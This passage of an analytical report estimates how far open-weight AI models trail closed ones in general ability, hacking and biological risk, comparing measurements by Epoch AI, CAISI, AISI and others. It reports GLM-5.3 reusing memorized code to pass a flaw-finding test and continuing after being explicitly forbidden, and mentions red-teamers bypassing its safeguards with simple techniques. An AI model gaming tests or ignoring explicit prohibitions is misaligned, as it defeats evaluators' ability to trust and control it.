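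The formula also treats everyone as having the same methods, but companies keep many of theirs secret. If followers learn each new method half a year after the leader, then with g = 5 and r = 10 the lag is about three and a half months longer. Secrecy favours the widening forecast, but a constant delay adds a constant amount, so the gap would keep growing only if secrets lasted longer or became more valuable. Open developers don't solve this problem by publishing their methods, because closed developers can read their papers too.

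Some methods also help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress it measured to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. In its experiments, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. If future methods also save more at larger scales, r will be higher for the leader than for its followers, which again favours a widening gap. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and open developers already use Transformers, so they share in this gain.

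The formula also leaves out unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues found no sign that companies are holding models back for longer, a trend that would support the widening forecast. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 114 days after mid-February 2026, when Cloutier and colleagues assume it finished training the related model Claude Mythos.

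Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which makes it look better than it is. Lambert thinks the best open developers do this a little and the worst do it a lot. In late October 2026, only three closed models scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index. Days later the firm introduced a new version with more private tests, on which eight closed models scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tuning may not explain the whole change, because the new version also covers scientific work, where open models are weaker. But a gap that looks steady on well-known tests could be widening in the work people want done.

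### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect a widening gap is that AI models now do some of the work of building their successors. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

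These figures overstate how much the company as a whole has sped up. Lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and people still choose most of the research questions. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a smaller sign of the same trend at OpenAI, where the share of working days on which contributors to the Codex project completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

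A closed developer can use a new model for research before anyone outside has access to it. It also has more chips for running copies of the model and testing their ideas. Its methods could then improve faster than everyone else's, which would lead to a better model and still faster research. If the leader's methods became 20-fold more efficient each year and the followers' only 10-fold, the lag would grow by a little under two months a year, even if compute grew at the same rate on both sides (g = 5). If the leader's methods improved 100-fold each year, the lag would grow by more than four months a year.

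Those who expect a steady lag reply that open models speed up research too. Anyone with enough hardware can use Kimi or GLM to write code and run experiments, and open developers can also pay to use the closed models that are on sale. If open developers get an AI researcher as good as the leader's six months after the leader does, their work speeds up six months later, and they can stay about six months behind. The gap in scores would still grow, because the leader would achieve more in each six months. Open models also give researchers everywhere a common starting point. Lambert describes how researchers in America and China experimented on Meta's Llama and later on Alibaba's Qwen, and how their findings influenced the models that followed.

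This reply is weakest on compute. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute that AI companies buy goes to experiments, and anyone who downloads a free model that can do AI research still needs chips to test its ideas.

There are also reasons to doubt that the leader's gains would keep compounding. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding more AI agents to a problem produces more repetition and wasted work. A July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI finds that even millions of automated researchers could get stuck on dividing up their work and combining the results. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the most extreme case, in which growth accelerates towards infinity within a finite time. That can happen only if the time between one improved system and the next shrinks rapidly towards zero. While a training run still takes months, followers have some time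 to copy each advance. But the leader could pull away without such an explosion if its research sped up more than theirs.

### Where the three forecasts part

The most direct test of these cases is how the gap changes over time. To overtake closed models, open models would have to close the gap, and an open developer would have to make some of the advances that others copy. A steady lag would rise and fall with each release but return to about the same level. A widening gap might appear first on new kinds of work, while scores on older tests still looked close.

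The forecasts also differ on the cost of training. Open developers can stay the same distance behind the leaders if their compute grows as fast, but they fall further behind if it doesn't. To overtake them, open developers would need comparable resources or a method that made the difference in resources unimportant.

A steady lag also requires companies or governments to keep paying for models that anyone can download, even as costs rise. Those who forecast a widening gap expect many of these funders to stop or to keep their best models closed. Open models could overtake closed ones only if funders were willing to give away the most capable model in the world, which would also be the most valuable one to sell.

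The last disagreement is about how much open developers depend on closed models. If most of their progress comes from copying those models, they can follow closely but have no clear way to take the lead, and closed developers could set them back by restricting access. Such restrictions would do little if open developers progress mostly through their own research, and they would then have a better chance of overtaking.

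## How far behind open-weight models have been

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide mainly because researchers use different tests and start counting the lag from different moments.

### Epoch AI's index

A single test rarely stays useful for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

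In October 2025, Epoch AI used the index to estimate the average lag since January 2023. Its researchers plotted the best overall score and the best open-weight score over time, then measured the time between the two lines at each score. The average was 3.5 months, which they reported as about three, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied more. It took about 14 months for an open model, DeepSeek-V2, to match GPT-4, but Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, matched the best closed model of that summer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

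Epoch AI used a different procedure for 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far. It then found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that open-weight model, and counted the days since. The average lag was four months. The score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

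To decide what counts as "significantly better", the researchers drew random samples from their test results and recalculated every model's score from each sample. They treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open model could therefore count as equal to a closed one despite a lower score. When they required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

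Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has 151.6 points. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 153.5, so on scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But two points is a small difference for scores this uncertain. If K2.6 came out ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro, a December model with 154.2 points, in one recalculation out of twenty, it would count as level with the frontier as it stood until early February, when closed developers released a better model. Its lag would then be only two and a half months.

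The stricter figure fits the 8-point score gap better, because the frontier rises 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to gain 8 points. Four months is therefore a low estimate. It is the age of the newest closed models that open ones might plausibly equal.

Epoch describes the 2026 gap of four months as slightly larger than the earlier one. But four months is well within the earlier estimate's confidence interval, and the two estimates used different procedures, so this is weak evidence that open models fell further behind.

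### Other measurements

Sebastian Raschka, who writes books and articles on language models, used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Artificial Analysis designed this index for comparing models over several years. For each open model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

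In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put DeepSeek roughly eight months behind. CAISI's method comes from the design of school exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ converts any number into a probability, and gives one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit results from 35 models and 16 sets of tests.

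On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That is a lag of six months instead of eight, but CAISI had changed some of its tests. It left out ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done poorly, and this may account for part of the improvement. CAISI's July assessment of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking.

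Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can do, using data from the evaluation group METR. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla found that this length was 1.74 times as long for closed models as for open ones. It has doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, and a factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, so the lag is 4.4 months. Mozilla also put the best open model five points behind on Epoch's index on 1 September, which is about four months at a rate of 14 points a year.

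Cloutier and colleagues ran most of their tests themselves, and ran each open model on the kind of hardware and software in use when it came out. Their six-month figure for the latest of their three eras of AI progress is for the same two models that CAISI matched, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, although most of the tests were different.

In *Prediction* (2026), Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, looked separately at 18 sets of results from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

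| Measurement | Period | Lag | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | Average over levels of score; near-ties count as catching up |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with strict matching | Average over days, for the best open model on each day |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months | Age of the closed model most like DeepSeek V4 Pro |
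| CAISI | June 2026 | About 6 months | Age of the closed model most like GLM-5.2 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | November 2025 to June 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months | Time until an open model passed a chosen closed one |
| Dborin | Up to June 2026 | Just under 5 months | Average over 18 sets of results |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Difference in the length of tasks that models can do |
| Raschka | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Age of the first closed score as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro's |
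| Raschka | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | The same for Amazon Ergo |

### One model, four lags

Estimates differ on how far Llama 3.1 trailed closed models when it came out in July 2024. Cloutier and colleagues put the gap at about seventeen months, Raschka put it at 71 days, and Epoch found no gap. On the coding test WeirdML, the gap was more than a year.

These answers differ partly because they measure the lag in different ways. Cloutier and colleagues counted from the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. By July 2024 closed developers had released much better models, and Llama 3.1 came close to those too. Raschka instead started from Llama 3.1's score and found that a closed model had first reached it in May 2024. Epoch went further by treating a small difference from the leader (128 points against 130 at the time) as a tie.

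A strong open release usually passes many levels of ability on the same day. Its lag behind closed models is shortest at the highest of these levels, because closed models reached that level last. Raschka's figure at release measures this shortest lag. The average lag over all levels is more useful for judging how long society has to prepare for a new ability, since the dangerous ability could be at any of them. Epoch's 2025 procedure comes closest to measuring that average.

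How far behind open-weight models appear also depends on the index. In late October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That same week, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Anyone who used only the second index would have concluded that an open developer had passed OpenAI's flagship.

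### Familiar tests make open models look closer

Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the test questions can end up in its training data. If this happens more with open models than with closed ones, the measured lag will be shorter than the real one.

The results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro suggest how large the effect could be. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results, put the lag at eight months.

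The largest differences were on tests that developers couldn't easily practise for. CAISI wrote one of these, PortBench, and has kept it private. It tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outsiders may have seen, the three scored 46%, 63% and 79%.

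GLM-5.2 had a similar profile. It scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, the same as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 42% on PortBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Zhipu had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Practice probably doesn't explain all of this. DeepSeek had reason to report tests on which its model did well. Some public tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. On three mathematics contests in CAISI's set, both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored at least 96%, so even a much better model could have scored at most four percentage points higher.

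Lambert suspects that China's leading open developers focus slightly more on public tests than American closed labs do, because they want to appear close behind. But Lambert also describes many obscure tests on which open models do surprisingly well, and calls it naive to attribute their success only to preparing for tests. Test scores can make closed models look better than they are, too. Gemini 3 scored extremely well, but Lambert thinks it has mattered little for agents, the area where companies are now trying out AI tools.

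WeirdML, another benchmark, uses unusual machine-learning problems that require a model to study unfamiliar data and write working code. The updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model on Cloutier's tests, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that neither it nor any other open model did so on WeirdML within eleven months. That analysis uses 19 tasks, and its conclusions are explicitly tentative.

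More recently, Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. Epoch estimates a similar lag of six to seven months for hacking. These lags are about two to three months longer than Epoch's headline estimate of four months.

How far open models lag depends partly on the kind of work. Open developers have concentrated on programming, for which practice material is plentiful. Dborin found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's coding index had fallen from fifteen months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately. In Mozilla's collection of results, most of them reported by developers, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same at working in a computer terminal, with 88.3 and 88.8 points. But Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points in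 professional work graded by experts. If these points work as they do in chess, a grader would prefer Fable's work to K3's about 63% of the time.

### Unreleased models and uneven releases

Unreleased closed models also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI says its estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason and because open models do worse on private tests.

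For example, Ergo matched Claude Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable's release. If Anthropic finished training a model of that standard 114 days before it released Fable, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, then Amazon published Ergo about nine and a half months after Anthropic first had such a model. But Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before publishing it, so the 175-day gap should be corrected only by the amount of time Anthropic waited beyond Amazon's own wait. That correction could be close to zero if both companies spent equally long on testing.

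Uneven release dates can push an estimate in either direction. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Counting from that date would give 52 days, but nobody outside the company could download the model then.

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed a hundred days later. If no other open model had beaten Kimi K3 in between, the lag would have grown to 195 days before falling to 64 with K3.1 Pro's release. It would have averaged about 145 days, or nearly five months, over that period. Raschka's short lags at release are therefore compatible with longer averages like Epoch's. Closed developers also release models more often than they used to. Cloutier and colleagues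 found that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released one every 51 days on average in the latest era, up from one every 120 days in the previous era.

A few smaller problems make open models look further behind than they are. One is that an index can't include a model until enough people have tested it. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that its latest estimate of the gap was probably too large because it had no scores yet for two promising open models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.

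Testers can also set up an open model badly. CAISI used a special prompt from Zhipu for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. To guard against setup mistakes, CAISI checked that it could reproduce some of Zhipu's published results. It also tested closed models with some safeguards turned off, so its measurements may overstate what an ordinary customer can get from those models.

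Practice on public tests is probably the largest of these biases, and unreleased models also make the lag look shorter than it is. The typical lag in general ability is therefore more likely to be about six months than four, though it is shorter for programming.

### Past forecasts

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. That was a fair description of how long open models had taken to match GPT-4, but later gaps have been shorter. On Cloutier's tests, open models matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months, and the general measurements from 2026 are all under a year.

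Dborin also made a less than serious forecast in June 2026. The lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on about 3 December 2026, so Dborin predicted a frontier open model on that day. Dborin then noted that the average lag across the 18 sets of results had stayed flat, and concluded that the lag could appear to be shrinking or steady depending on the choice of test.

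Raschka published new measurements on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with 337 points to 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, so this isn't an exact test of the line. But the three-month lag is well above the line's forecast of zero and closer to the flat average of five months.

Mozilla's data can be extrapolated in the same way. The length of tasks that open models can do has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month and close the gap of 0.8 of a doubling in roughly eleven months. The failure of Dborin's line is a good reason not to rely on this projection. A follower can improve quickly while it copies others' work, then slow down as it runs out of things to copy.

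Kimi K3 was still about twelve weeks behind at launch by Raschka's method, so Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) read too much into a single release. According to the article, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3's results were still impressive. It came first in the website-code contest mentioned earlier and beat Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text answers.

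Lambert's February 2026 forecast of a six-to-nine-month lag has been more accurate. Both of CAISI's results fall within that range, as do Epoch's results for furniture and hacking. Raschka's figures for the two Kimi models are well below it, and Lambert's December estimate for Chinese models is also lower.

### The trend

Open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed ones since 2023. They took more than a year to match GPT-4, and no closed model since then has led for that long on the broad measurements. In data from Cloutier and colleagues, catch-up times fell from seventeen months to about five, but this trend is less certain than it looks because WeirdML showed no sign of it in 2025.

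The lag in general ability has shown no clear trend since the start of 2025. Epoch's two averages are statistically indistinguishable, and Dborin's average over many tests barely moved. The lag has narrowed a great deal in programming and seems to have widened a little in most other areas, at least up to June 2026.

The gap may have started narrowing again in the second half of 2026. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But one company released both Kimi models, within four months of each other. Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in July 2024, and less than two months later OpenAI released its first reasoning model and widened the gap again.

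## How far behind they are on hacking and biological risk

Open-weight models can lag the frontier by less or more in a dangerous ability than they do in general. In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model six months older in general ability, but in hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. In October, however, Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind on hacking, more than the four months it had measured for general ability in the spring.

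Open models may improve faster at hacking than at other tasks, because hacking draws heavily on programming, the skill that open developers have worked on most. But a developer can deliberately limit this ability, as Moonshot tried to do by cutting hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model can also leap ahead in one area. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

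For policy, open models' lag in dangerous abilities matters more than their lag in general ability, because defenders need to know when attackers will have a tool that can break into their networks, and who will be able to use it. Most criminals could never have used Mythos Preview, and the closed models on general sale have safeguards that make hacking with them harder. A somewhat weaker model that anyone can download could therefore do more to expand what an ordinary criminal can do.

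### The UK study

AISI's July 2026 study compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI used 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 require roughly one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

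GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both open models still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and let models process much more text.

AISI also gave the models a longer task, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, starting with a foothold in the network. GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model of its time at hacking.

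AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range describes only GLM-5.2, the best open model, since DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the network attack. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through a simulated attack lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track during a long task.

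The simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones. They have no defenders who respond to an intrusion, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI also warned against using these results to predict how long the next lag will be. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all came out in February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, and no open model had yet matched those jumps.

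The open models were much cheaper. On the short tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so one attempt with the closed model cost as much as about 44 with the open one. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so the true costs may differ.

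### Kimi K3 and complete attacks

A hacker needs to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures only the second step. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns partial credit as it gains more control over the program, and full marks for arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code.

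In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 earned all its points for partial progress. It didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 on average. Its score therefore understates how far it trails those models, at least for an attacker who needs a working exploit.

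On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

An unreliable model can still be dangerous if attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in ten, that chance is 65% for ten attempts and 96% for thirty. But if p is estimated from one success in ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. In a real network, early failures might also alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to succeed.

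Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. As in CAISI's earlier tests, the American models ran with some of their safeguards off.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after the Kimi K3 results came out. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Zhipu considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments.

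Zhipu's partners had two weeks to look for problems, but that is a very short time for the rest of the world to repair its software. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models for longer, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that organisations have to register with those companies to use the models.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with 743 billion weights. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, attributed the newer model's gains to post-training. Zhipu calls the hacking skills "emergent", which suggests they were a by-product of training the model to code. But Axios reports that the company also had the model practise finding vulnerabilities. Either way, a large rise in hacking ability didn't require another round of pre-training.

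Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Zhipu's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, suggest a similar improvement. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double what British and American testers had measured for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, scored 78%.

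Another test, CyberGym, gives a model the description of an old flaw in a program and checks whether the model can make the program crash. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Mythos 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached about the highest score the test allows, so the near-tie is weak evidence that these models are equally capable.

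Familiar code can inflate scores for finding flaws too. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used code memorized from training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can more easily spot what someone has changed. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this doesn't necessarily make open models look better by comparison. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorized code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it.

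### Five months behind, or six to seven

In a November 2026 report on Chinese AI models, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that an American developer had found GLM-5.3 able to build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume that Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. A few weeks before the report, Epoch AI had estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

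The committees didn't name the developer, but it was almost certainly Anthropic, which published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. They also got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Zhipu's two weeks of safety work evidently left the model easy to misuse even before anyone altered the weights. In *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Abdullahi (2026) describes the result a little more cautiously than the committees, since "nears" implies a small gap.

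Anthropic has an interest in the finding, because it competes with Zhipu and the finding supports its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, and the Japanese results are consistent with this.

The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Anthropic asked whether GLM-5.3 had the particular ability that made Mythos Preview dangerous. Epoch looked for when the best closed models had the same overall score on its hacking index, which combined about fifteen tests in its June version.

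The jump in April probably explains much of the rest. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, when Mythos Preview was less than five months old, but a lag of six to seven months would match it to a closed model from around February. If an open model scored just below Mythos Preview, its closest match could be a closed model from February or March, before the jump. A small shortfall in score can therefore add two months to the measured lag when closed models improve in one large step.

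ExploitBench results suggest that GLM-5.3 fell short of Mythos Preview. CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview, and Zhipu reported 54% for GLM-5.3. But Zhipu's comparison also lists 78% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as only modestly better than Mythos Preview. CAISI and Zhipu therefore probably used different setups, and Mythos Preview would probably have led GLM-5.3 by more than three points under the same conditions.

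GLM-5.3 also seems weaker at carrying out an attack from beginning to end. Irregular tested it on 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents, and it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It therefore completed at most 23% of its runs. Mythos Preview completed 29% on the same benchmark, although Irregular may have changed the scenarios between the two tests.

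Later work by Epoch AI shows that the two readings are compatible. On 29 October, it reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes reached users. The model did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A model can therefore be half a year behind on average and still be able to threaten software that hundreds of millions of people use.

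Six to seven months is therefore the better estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking overall. The ability that worried Anthropic took roughly five months to become available to anyone with enough hardware.

| Tester | Open model | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
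| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, several tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier at the time | 6–7 months |
| Anthropic, exploit building | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 5 months |

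Of these testers, only AISI has comparable figures for 2025 and 2026, and it found that the lag had shrunk. Epoch's autumn estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range for the summer, so the lag may have stopped shrinking once open developers had to match the April models. It's hard to be sure, because Epoch and AISI used different tests.

### Biological risk

The main worry in biology is that a model could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Testers can't safely check this from start to finish, as they can with hacking on a simulated network. Instead, they can give the model a set of questions, have experts probe it for dangerous help, or run a trial that compares people who use the model with people who don't (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

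OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before it published their weights in August 2025, as part of a study of what people might do by tampering with them. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model, which was released less than four months before gpt-oss. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss. The best models, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

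The lag on this test was short, but such close scores are little help in judging which model would be most useful in a laboratory. A model could also answer every question as well as an expert and still be unable to guide a beginner through months of practical work.

According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, and it went ahead. A common way to judge such a decision is by marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to what people can already do. Other open models were about as capable, so the marginal risk of gpt-oss was probably small. But when many developers reason this way, each release raises the baseline for the next, and a series of small additions can lead to a model that nobody would have published in one step.

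Later results cover stronger models but are less precise. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, all of which could serve legitimate or harmful research.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though it was more cautious than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so these results measure safeguards and can't show how far behind open models are. On a separate test of difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, Claude Opus 4.8 80% and Mythos Preview 83%. Open models are evidently close behind in scientific reasoning, but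 that is only one of the things a person would need to do harm.

None of these tests shows how much an open model with its safeguards removed would help a particular kind of person, such as a lone beginner or a trained biologist with a laboratory. Zhang argues that developers often leave this unstated when they test for misuse, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare.

In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the best-funded closed developers, acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction, though it could still monitor how people used the model. If open models reach the same level in biology a few months later, their developers will face the same uncertainty without being able to watch for misuse.

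### Use by attackers and defenders

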